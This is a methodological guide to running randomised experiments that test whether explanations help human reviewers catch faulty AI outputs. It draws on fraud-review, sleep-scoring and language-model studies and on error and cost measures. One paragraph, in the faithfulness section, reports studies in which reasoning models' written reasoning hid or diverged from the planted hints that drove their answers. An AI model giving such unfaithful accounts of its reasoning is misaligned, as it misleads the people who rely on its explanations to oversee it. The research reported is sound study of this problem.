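# How to run experiments that compare AI explanations using human reviewers

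## What the experiment compares

An explanation experiment is a controlled experiment in which human reviewers judge an AI system's outputs, such as answers, predictions or decisions. Some outputs come with one kind of explanation, some with another and some with none. The experimenters know which outputs are faulty, meaning wrong by a standard of truth fixed in advance, but the reviewers do not. The experimenters can then count how often reviewers accept faulty outputs or reject correct ones, and see whether the counts differ depending on the explanation.

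The experiment has a practical motive. Many organisations want a person to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. An explanation seems likely to help that person, but explanations cost money to produce and take time to read, and some can make a reviewer worse at the job.

### From website visitors to reviewers

Web companies run experiments like this every day. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the simplest version, the A/B test. Software randomly assigns each visitor to a control, usually the existing page, or a treatment, the page with a change. Returning visitors see the same version. After a week or more, the company compares the two groups on a metric such as revenue per user. An A/B/n test works the same way but has several treatments.

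Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, write K for the number of variants, or arms, and observe that even with more than two arms the search for the best one typically reduces to comparing each treatment with the control. Where the metric is an average, each of those comparisons is a subtraction:

estimated effect = (average in the treatment arm) − (average in the control arm)

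The difference between the groups' results is informative because reviewers were assigned to groups at random. If reviewers chose their own explanations, the more careful ones might choose those that quote sources, and the effect of their care would look like an effect of the quotations.

Much of this applies to reviewers too, but they are scarce. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend having at least thousands of users for a web test, and small effects require far more. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a shop whose average visitor spends $1.25 needs 147,456 visitors per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in that average. Studies with reviewers are much smaller. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) had 308 people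 answer difficult questions with a language model's help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, ran ten conditions side by side, with about 72 raters in each.

Small groups can be enough because each reviewer makes many judgements. In the ten conditions at Google DeepMind, reviewers judged about 36 items each on average. But 36 judgements from one person are not 36 independent observations, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful on every item.

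Reviewers also learn. Jain and colleagues found that unassisted raters were 75.1% accurate at first and 82.7% accurate in a later wave, when raters from the same pool had had more practice. The form of assistance that had worked best, a display of search results and quoted evidence, no longer gave a measurable benefit on the difficult items in the later wave. A fuller display, which included the model's verdicts and confidence, now pushed accuracy below that of unassisted raters. The researchers did not assign practice at random, so part of the rise may reflect which raters came back. Still, the ranking of explanations among beginners may not hold for the same people a few weeks later. Kohavi and Longbotham warn of a milder form of this problem in web experiments, "novelty" and "primacy" effects, where the initial effect of a change differs from its long-term effect. They advise running the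 test long enough to estimate the long-term effect.

The setting also differs. *A/B Testing* (2023), a systematic literature review, reserves the term "A/B testing" for experiments on the end users of a running system and notes that other controlled experiments typically take place offline. An explanation experiment usually starts offline, on a prepared set of outputs, because researchers have to establish the truth about each output before they can score the reviewers. It uses the same design as an A/B/n test (several arms, a control, and random assignment), but testing on live traffic comes later.

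### The kinds of explanation

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, counts any information that helps people understand a model as an explanation. This broad definition is convenient for an experiment, which compares only what appears on the reviewer's screen.

*Feature scores* are numbers that show how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. In Ma's example of a model that predicts a person's income, occupation might get a high score and body weight a low one. If the scores were reversed, a reviewer would have a reason to doubt the prediction. The scores may be the model's own coefficients if the model is simple, but a separate method has to estimate them afterwards if the model is more opaque.

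*Similar cases* let the reviewer reason by comparison. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments with people, mentions a tool that lets pathologists search for similar images when they diagnose prostate cancer.

A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Ma gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved. The explanation might be that the application would have succeeded with a somewhat higher income.

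A *step-by-step rationale* is a written argument for the output, and language models often supply one without being asked. For example, Kim and colleagues note that a model will typically answer a mathematical question with a derivation as well as a result.

*Quoted sources* are passages relevant to the output, taken from documents. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that searches the web, selects evidence and displays verbatim quotations, usually a couple of sentences long, with the URLs of the pages they come from. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler version that consists of clickable links.

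A *critique* points out flaws in the output. Jain and colleagues mention CriticGPT, an AI critic that outperformed individual people, although people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

A rationale gives reasons to accept the output, while a critique gives reasons to reject it. A quotation need not favor either side, and the reviewer can check it without trusting the model. Feature scores come mostly from systems that classify or score cases, while rationales, quotations and critiques suit systems that write text. Including all six kinds of explanation would therefore make sense in few experiments.

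### Helpful explanations and faithful ones

People might want two different things from an explanation: help in deciding whether the output is right, or a true account of how the model arrived at it. The second property is called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and point out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

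Helpfulness differs from plausibility, since a convincing explanation of a faulty output does harm. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Suppose a model gives the correct boiling point of a substance because the figure occurred many times in its training data, and then writes out a derivation from physical principles. The derivation is not how the model got the figure, but a chemist can check each line and have good grounds for accepting the answer. A complete record of the model's numerical operations would be perfectly faithful but useless to the chemist.

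For language models, the gap between an explanation and what actually produced the answer is large enough to matter. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as a description of why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a test on 12 openly available reasoning models, which write a long working text before the answer that the user sees. The questions included misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model's answer followed the hint, the working text and the visible answer diverged, with rates for single models from 19.6% to 94.7%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises related work in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Both results depend on hints that researchers planted. They show that written reasoning can leave out what influenced the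 answer, but how often this happens on ordinary questions is less clear.

Reviewers cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output, because they see only the explanation and the output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) relays the argument that studies with participants capture how persuasive an explanation is, but that its faithfulness is difficult to assess this way. To measure faithfulness, researchers instead intervene on the model. They cut its reasoning short, remove a step or insert an error, and check whether the answer changes.

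An explanation experiment with reviewers measures how helpful the explanations are. That is the right target for checking outputs, but not when somebody is entitled to know the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and a good result with reviewers would not justify using it.

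### Why the question needs an experiment

Picking the explanation that looks best is a poor substitute for an experiment, because people often misjudge which ideas will work. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas teams tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve, even though someone had thought each idea worth building.

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The team checked those by hand and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

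The true share is probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that mentions its user study only in the body, and the total includes work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with reviewers may be irrelevant. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only bring the figure to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had an evaluation with users. By either estimate, most people who propose an explanation method have not tested it on its intended users. Some of the 128 studies are also of little help. Thirteen do not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, which a participant could answer "yes" while missing every faulty output.

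Studies that measured reviewers' decisions have produced results too mixed to substitute for a new experiment. Kim and colleagues found that written explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with unassisted rating. On the items where the AI was least confident, only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. That gain is modest, and as the best of nine comparisons it may be partly due to chance. Warren and colleagues compared two kinds of written explanation with a bare restatement of the verdict. People accepted incorrect verdicts 39% of the time with one kind, 32% with the other and 36% with the restatement, differences small enough to be due to chance. A study of that size could have missed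 a small effect, but it may also matter that all participants could open the underlying evidence with a click, and nearly all did. An explanation that misleads people who have nothing else to go on may be harmless when they can also read the documents it describes.

### An invented example

The following study and its numbers are invented. A company uses a language model to answer factual questions. A reviewer accepts or rejects each answer before it goes out, and the company wants to know what to show the reviewer. It compares four arms: the answer alone (the control), the answer with a step-by-step rationale, the answer with quoted sources, and the answer with a critique.

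Take the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1871, and the correct year is 1869.

| Arm | What the reviewer sees beside the answer "1871" |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Step-by-step rationale | Work on the canal began in 1859. It took twelve years. The canal therefore opened in 1871. |
| Quoted sources | A sentence from an opera guide: Verdi's *Aida* had its first performance in Cairo in December 1871. |
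| Critique | The year looks wrong. The opening ceremonies took place in November 1869. |

The rationale reads smoothly, but its second step is wrong because the work took ten years. The quotation is accurate but has nothing to do with the opening of the canal, and a hurried reviewer may not notice this. The critique is right here, but on another question it might object to a correct answer. If the model took its date from the opera, the rationale is unfaithful as well as wrong. Reviewers in the rationale arm can't know this, but they don't need to know it to reject the answer.

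The company recruits 48 reviewers and prepares 120 answers, 40 of them faulty. Each reviewer judges 40 answers, 10 in each of the four arms, which gives 48 × 40 = 1,920 judgements, or 480 per arm. If the company spreads the answers evenly, each answer receives 16 judgements, four per arm, so each arm collects 160 judgements of faulty answers and 320 of correct ones.

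## A fraud review study whose answer changed with its design

The company in the invented example has made choices that could affect its result. A third of its test answers are faulty, and its reviewers can only accept or reject them. Two experiments on payment fraud, with the same three professional analysts, show how much such choices can matter. In the first, the analysts made more accurate decisions when they saw a model's risk score with explanations than when they saw the score alone. In the second, which had a different design, adding explanations no longer improved accuracy.

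The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and the explanations were feature scores. Because the studies tested an older kind of AI system, they are not a sound basis for predicting whether a language model's rationale or critique would help a reviewer today. They are useful because one question was put to the same people twice under different conditions, which is rare.

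### The first study

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose model scored each payment for fraud risk. Analysts decided the cases the model was unsure about, using details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction.

The experiment had three stages. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data only, then 200 more with the model's score added. In the last stage they also saw an explanation of the score, and judged 300 payments for each of three explanation methods. One method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of a payment and fits a simple model to their scores. The other two, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, calculate each feature's contribution from the decision trees themselves. To keep the comparison fair, the team displayed all three in the same format,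 listing the six features with the largest contributions in green if they lowered the risk score and red if they raised it. The features listed for a score often differed between methods, and LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of theirs in common.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
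| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points over the score alone, but analysts were still less accurate than they had been with no help from the model. Based on these figures, a manager who had already decided to show the score would probably add an explanation too.

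The evidence for doing so was weak. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so a coin toss would have been right about half the time, and the analysts with the score alone did barely better than that. Almost anything would have looked good by comparison. The gain was also not statistically significant, even though the team accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm, where many researchers accept 5%. They had planned the last stage to detect a difference of 15 points, and the observed gains were about half that or less.

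### What changed in the second study

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a new experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen before. Four of the researchers had also worked on the first study, and the team posted a first version of the paper in 2022. They wanted the experiment to be closer to the analysts' real work.

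The first change was to the share of payments that were fraudulent. In the first study, the researchers resampled the data until half the payments were fraudulent, while the second study matched the analysts' real queue, where about 15% were. This share corresponds to the fault rate, the proportion of faulty outputs, in an experiment on AI answers. It affects how to interpret accuracy, since approving every payment gives 50% accuracy in the first study and about 85% in the second. It may also affect how analysts behave, since people who rarely see fraud may be slower to suspect it.

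The second study also let analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could in the live system. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst would always be right but take another 600 seconds.

In two more arms, analysts saw placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If analysts do as well with placebos as with real explanations, the content of the real ones probably doesn't help them.

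Each arm now had 500 payments. After each decision, analysts in every arm answered the same questions about their confidence and the quality of the information. In the first study they had answered questions only about the explanations, so there was no baseline for their opinions.

### Percent dollar regret

The last change was to the outcome. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a shop loses more from a stolen laptop than from a stolen phone case, and approving a fraud costs it more than declining an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions. Because their weights are the same for every payment, their formula can take this form:

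regret = [(β + δλ) × (value of legitimate payments declined) + α × (value of frauds approved)] ÷ [(1 + λ) × (value of all legitimate payments)]

The denominator is the revenue that perfect decisions would produce. A legitimate customer brings in the value of the payment and, on average, λ times that value in later business. The team set λ at 3, so each legitimate dollar counts as four dollars of revenue.

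The first term on the top line is the cost of declining an honest customer's payment. The customer may pay another way, so the sale is lost only with probability β, set at 0.5. With probability δ, set at 0.1, the customer never returns, and later business valued at 3 times the sale is lost too. The cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 dollars for each dollar declined.

The second term is the cost of letting a fraud through. The shop refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraudsters or face penalties from card processors. The weight α covers all of this with a cost of 3 dollars per dollar approved. (The paper prints α as −3, since the loss enters the revenue sum with a minus sign.)

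Suppose that 20 payments of $100 each include three frauds. One analyst approves everything. Another catches two of the frauds but declines two honest customers. Both make three mistakes, so both are 85% accurate, but their regret, the cost of their mistakes as a share of possible revenue, differs. The possible revenue from the 17 honest payments is 17 × $400 = $6,800. Each approved fraud costs $300, and each declined honest customer costs $80. The first analyst's mistakes cost 3 × $300 = $900, a regret of 13.2%. The second's cost $300 + 2 × $80 = $460, a regret of 6.8%.

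The weights are estimates, based on the data and on conversations with the analysts. The researchers varied them and report that the findings held.

### The gain disappears

Lower regret is better in this table of the second study's results.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
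| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

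Regret was slightly higher with each of the three explainers than the 8.9% with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. (TreeSHAP, one of the three, is the version of SHAP for decision trees.) Random features did about as well as the score. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest regret, so a team that looked only at accuracy might have picked it.

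The score cut the average decision time by 28 seconds, from 79 with data only to 51. Adding explanations raised it again, by about 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter and 16 with TreeSHAP, and both increases were statistically significant. These averages appear to include an assumed 600 seconds for each escalation. If so, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds with data only and 13 of the 51 with the score. Most of the time saved by the score would then come from analysts escalating fewer payments, and the size of that saving would depend heavily on the 600-second assumption. The slowdown from TreeSHAP would depend on it less, since only about 6 of its 16 seconds would come from extra escalations.

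Explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. The share of decisions they called "sure" was more than 10 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, and they rated their information more highly. With placebo explanations, their confidence fell back to about the level of the score alone, and they rated their information lower than when they had no explanation, so they evidently noticed that the placebos were useless. Yet they escalated fewer payments with placebos than in any other arm, though less confident analysts might be expected to escalate more. A questionnaire would have ranked the real explanations far above the placebos, but the analysts' decisions gave no reason to prefer them.

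### How much the reversal proves

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, which they say found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that this gain was not significant. The results therefore differ less than that description suggests, since the earlier study found a promising but uncertain gain and the later one found no visible gain.

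The new outcome measure can't fully explain the changed result, because accuracy, the old measure, showed no gain from explanations in the second study either. Accuracy was between 80.9% and 83.2% with the three explainers, against 82.2% with the score alone.

The lower share of fraud doesn't explain by arithmetic alone why explanations lost their lead over the score. If the analysts in the first study had caught fraud and declined honest customers at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score alone, and between 78% and 80.5% with the explainers. Explanations would therefore have kept their lead over the score. They would also have overtaken the data-only arm, which beat them in the original results, so the mix of cases can change a ranking without any change in behaviour.

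Several explanations remain possible. The analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was rarer or when they could escalate. They had already done one such experiment and may have learned from it. The low accuracy with the score alone in the first study may have been partly bad luck. The team changed all these conditions together, so nobody can say which mattered. Finding out would take another experiment that changed one condition at a time, for example by offering escalation for some payments and not others.

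The second study also kept some weaknesses of the first. With only three analysts, the researchers randomly assigned payments to arms, but not people. The analysts worked through the arms in a fixed order: data only, the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Any effect of practice or fatigue is therefore mixed with the effect of the explanations. Varying the order could have reduced this problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would make the placebos look better than they should in a comparison with TreeSHAP.

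Practice probably doesn't explain the slowdown, though, because people usually get faster as they repeat a task, and the explanation arms came after the faster score-only arm. Fatigue could explain it. In the first study, the same order could have contributed to the apparent benefit of explanations, because the analysts had more experience by the time they saw them.

The analysts also differ from one another. The slowdowns remained at about 14 and 16 seconds in a regression that allowed for each analyst's usual speed and the value of the payment. But the regression can't show how a fourth analyst would respond to an explanation. The retailer had only these three analysts for this work, so this limitation matters mainly to anyone else who wants to use the results.

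Finally, finding no significant difference in regret doesn't show that explanations have no effect. An arm of 500 payments with 15% fraud contains only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49.3% of them with the score alone and about 38% to 41% with the explainers. A real drop of that size would hurt the retailer, but with so few frauds the observed drop could easily be chance. Regret is even noisier, because a few large payments can dominate it. Analysts caught the same share of fraud with LIME as with random features, and declined slightly fewer honest customers, yet regret was 11.6% in one arm and 9.0% in the other. The gap must come largely from which payments they got wrong. The study gives the retailer no reason to adopt these explanations, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

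### A later test with sleep scorers

Few such experiments use professionals, even now. For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Kraft, Theissler and colleagues recruited eight people who score sleep recordings for a living. Many others declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that their expertise would become public. The participants marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. A neural network suggested where each arousal began.

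The design crossed two factors. The suggestions appeared either from the start or as a check after the scorer had finished a first pass by hand. They also came either alone or with explanations showing the model's confidence over time, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and the signals that had influenced it most. Every scorer worked in all four conditions and scored about three hours of recorded sleep in each.

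When scorers received the suggestions as a check, the median score for finding individual arousals was about 30% better with explanations than without them. The explanations and the checking step both took extra time. Most scorers preferred getting help from the start, which was faster, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

This result appears much better for explanations than the one from the fraud analysts, but it may partly reflect which recordings were used. Kraft and colleagues avoided the fixed sequence by randomising the order of the four conditions for each scorer. However, they tied each condition to a single patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers. Explained suggestions after a first pass always meant one patient, and bare suggestions after a first pass always meant another. The network performed about equally well on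 these two recordings, and the researchers adjusted for its performance in their comparison, but one patient's arousals may still have been easier for people to judge. Rotating the recordings between conditions would have helped. Adding scorers wouldn't have, because they would all have seen the same recordings in the same conditions.

The standard of truth raises a separate doubt. It came from routine clinical work in which one expert had scored each recording, and the network had learned from other recordings in the same collection. When the eight scorers worked unaided, their agreement with one another and with the clinical record was only about 0.1 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers built a second standard from the combined judgements, but only for the two recordings that people had first scored by hand, and they used it only as a secondary check.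 A scorer could improve against the clinical standard just by agreeing with a network trained to imitate it. Part of the 30% gain may therefore reflect how readily scorers accepted the network's scores, whether or not those scores were right.

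## Deciding what counts as better

In the second fraud study, the explainer that did best on accuracy did worst on percent dollar regret. A team can avoid arguing over such a conflict by naming one primary outcome, the measure it will use to decide which explainer is better, before it collects any data. The right measure depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform.

The company in the invented example has to decide what its reviewers will see beside each answer in their daily work. Suppose an accepted answer goes straight to the customer, and a rejected one goes to an employee who writes a new answer. Rejecting a correct answer wastes some of that employee's time, while accepting a faulty one misinforms a customer. The company wants the display that keeps the total harm from these mistakes low, so it needs to know how often reviewers reject correct answers and accept faulty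 ones with each display, how often answers are faulty in real work, and how much harm each mistake does.

### Counting the mistakes

Three simple measures describe the reviewers' verdicts:

overreliance = faulty answers accepted ÷ all faulty answers judged

underreliance = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers judged

accuracy = right verdicts ÷ all verdicts

The invented results, rounded, are as follows.

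| Arm | Correct answers accepted | Faulty answers rejected | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 87% | 36% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 93% | 30% | 72% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Quoted sources | 90% | 57% | 79% | 1.46 | 0.55 |
| Critique | 84% | 63% | 77% | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Overreliance is 100% minus the second column of percentages, which gives 64% in the control, 70% with the rationale, 43% with sources and 37% with the critique. Underreliance is 13%, 7%, 10% and 16%, respectively. Since two thirds of the test answers are correct, accuracy in the control is ⅔ × 87% + ⅓ × 36% = 70%. That is a poor result, because a reviewer who accepted every answer without reading it would score 67%.

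### Telling faults apart and being willing to reject

Reviewers can catch more faults by rejecting more answers overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes between this willingness to reject and the ability to tell faulty answers from correct ones.

The theory treats each answer as raising some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty answers raise more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer rejects an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of answer, two formulas recover the hidden quantities from the observed rates:

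d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty answers that reviewers reject, and F is the share of correct answers that they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for correct answers, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell faulty answers from correct ones. The bias c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means reviewers need a lot of suspicion before they reject.

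In the control, z(36%) is −0.36 and z(13%) is −1.13, which gives a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.74. The rationale raises d′ to 0.95, so reviewers are slightly better at telling faulty answers from correct ones. But it also raises c to 1.00, which means they accept answers more readily. This outweighs the better discrimination, and they catch fewer faults than with no explanation. The critique lowers c, and its reviewers catch the most faults, although those with quoted sources are better at telling faulty answers from correct ones.

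The company shouldn't make d′ its primary outcome, because customers are affected by verdicts, which depend on the threshold as well as d′. Both d′ and the threshold are more useful for finding out why an arm did well and whether better instructions might improve it.

### From the test set to real use

A third of the test answers are faulty, because a test set with few faults would say little about how reviewers handle them. Suppose that only 10% of the answers in the company's real queue are faulty. If p is the real fault rate, the accuracy to expect there is:

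accuracy in use = (1 − p) × (share of correct answers accepted) + p × (share of faulty answers rejected)

This still counts both mistakes equally. Suppose also that the company puts the cost of a missed fault at 10 and the cost of a false rejection at 1. With M and R for these two costs:

cost per answer = p × M × overreliance + (1 − p) × R × underreliance

For quoted sources, this is 0.1 × 10 × 0.43 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.43 + 0.09 = 0.52.

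| Arm or policy | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy at a 10% fault rate | Cost per answer at a 10% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70% | 81.9% | 0.757 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 72% | 86.7% | 0.763 |
| Quoted sources | 79% | 86.7% | 0.520 |
| Critique | 77% | 81.9% | 0.514 |
| Accept everything | 66.7% | 90.0% | 1.000 |
| Reject everything | 33.3% | 10.0% | 0.900 |

The ranking changes twice across the columns, even though the reviewers' behaviour is the same in each. On the test set, quoted sources rank first. At the real fault rate, the rationale ties with quoted sources, and the critique drops to the level of the control. When costs are included, the critique has the lowest cost by a narrow margin, and the rationale is slightly worse than no explanation.

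The reason is how each measure weights a percentage point of faults caught against a percentage point of correct answers accepted. Test-set accuracy weights them 1 to 2, the ratio of faulty to correct answers in the test set. Accuracy at a 10% fault rate weights them 1 to 9. The cost measure multiplies the weight on faults by 10, so the ratio becomes 10 to 9. With the critique, reviewers catch 6 points more faults than with quoted sources but accept 6 points fewer correct answers. That improves the score only when faults carry the greater weight, as they do only in the cost measure. With the rationale, reviewers accept 6 points more correct answers than with the control but catch 6 points fewer faults, so the rationale scores better than the control on both accuracy measures and worse on cost.

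Another weakness of accuracy at the real fault rate is that it ranks a reviewer who accepts everything above every arm, which implies that the company should drop the review. Yet accepting everything has the highest cost of any policy in the table. If the company employs reviewers because missed faults are expensive, its primary outcome should reflect that expense, and cost per answer is the natural choice.

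Costs and fault rates are estimates, though, and small errors in them can reverse a close result. At a 10% fault rate, the critique beats quoted sources only if a missed fault costs more than 9 times as much as a false rejection. If it costs 10 times as much, the critique wins only when the fault rate is above about 9.1%. The company is unlikely to know either number that precisely, so it should treat the two displays as equally good on cost, even before accounting for chance variation in the results. Both displays still beat the control by a wide margin under any plausible estimates.

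Reweighting also assumes that reviewers treat a given answer the same way whether faults are common or rare, but they may not. The calculation corrects only for the mix of answers, so detecting a change in reviewers' behaviour requires a test at the real fault rate.

### Following the AI more often

Many studies report how often people follow the AI's advice, usually called reliance or agreement. This is a poor primary outcome because it rises whether people accept more correct outputs or more faulty ones. In the example, reviewers accept 79% of the test answers in the control and 85% with the rationale, but the company can't tell from those two figures whether the rationale helps.

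Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with real participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online to judge, from short descriptions, either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones had surpassed before data collection ended. One group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also read an explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their choice was right.

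The explanations affected how often people followed the prediction, though only the neutral style differed significantly from the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis that separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the extra agreement was with the wrong ones. A team that had chosen reliance as its primary outcome would have reported a success, even though accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

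The finding on accuracy doesn't prove that explanations made no difference. The model was right in about 70% of cases. If an explanation raised agreement by 5 percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. People would gain those 2 points by following the model more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

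Researchers have tried to define a kind of reliance that is good by definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured "appropriate reliance" and found three approaches. Ten studies looked only at final decisions, as the formulas for overreliance and underreliance above do. Another ten also recorded what people had decided before they saw the AI's advice, and calculated two ratios:

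relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

The remaining two studies measured "technology dominance", or how much advice pushes people's decisions in a good or bad direction. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this approach also compares first and final decisions, but uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Comparing figures across papers requires care because the same term can have different definitions. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis list, for example, overreliance is a share of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

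Recording reviewers' decisions before they see the AI's advice distinguishes those the AI misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone, but committing to a view first may change how they treat the advice. The company's reviewers won't record a first verdict in the live queue, so a test that requires one would measure a different task. Random assignment already gives the company the comparison it needs. Reviewers accept 64% of faulty answers without an explanation and 70% with the rationale, so on average the rationale misleads them on another 6% of faulty answers, though nobody can identify which ones.

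### Time and confidence

Review time should run from when the answer appears to when the reviewer gives a verdict, including the time spent reading the explanation. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the explanation appeared word by word, and the clock started only when the text was complete. They found that decisions took longest with the extremely persuasive style, but their measure leaves out the time the text took to appear. Total review time was therefore longer for every written explanation than their figures suggest.

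The company can include review time in its primary outcome if it can assign that time a dollar value. Suppose one unit of cost is a dollar and a reviewer costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. The critique saves about 24 cents per answer compared with the control, so it would lose that advantage if it added more than about 24 seconds to each review. It saves only 0.6 cents per answer compared with quoted sources, so it would lose that advantage if each review took even one second longer than with quoted sources.

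Confidence is useful when reviewers know how far to trust their own judgement, for example in deciding which answers deserve a second look. To measure this, the company can ask for the probability that an answer is faulty. Reviewers are well calibrated if about 20% of the answers to which they give a 20% chance of being faulty turn out to be so. The Brier score puts a number on the quality of such estimates:

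Brier score = average of (stated probability of a fault − outcome)²

A reviewer's score is the squared difference between their estimated probability that an answer is faulty and the outcome, which is 1 for a faulty answer and 0 for a correct one. Lower scores are better. If an answer gives the wrong date for the Suez Canal, a reviewer who estimated a 10% chance of a fault scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who estimated 70% scores 0.09.

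If a third of the test answers are faulty, a reviewer who gives each one a one-third chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the faulty answers from the sound ones. That reviewer's Brier score would be 0.22, so reviewers must score below 0.22 to show that they can tell the answers apart. Ratings on an unlabelled scale give less information than probabilities. Marusich and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They could check whether people were right more often when they felt surer, but not whether people were calibrated, because a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to a specific chance of being right. They found no evidence that the explanations changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

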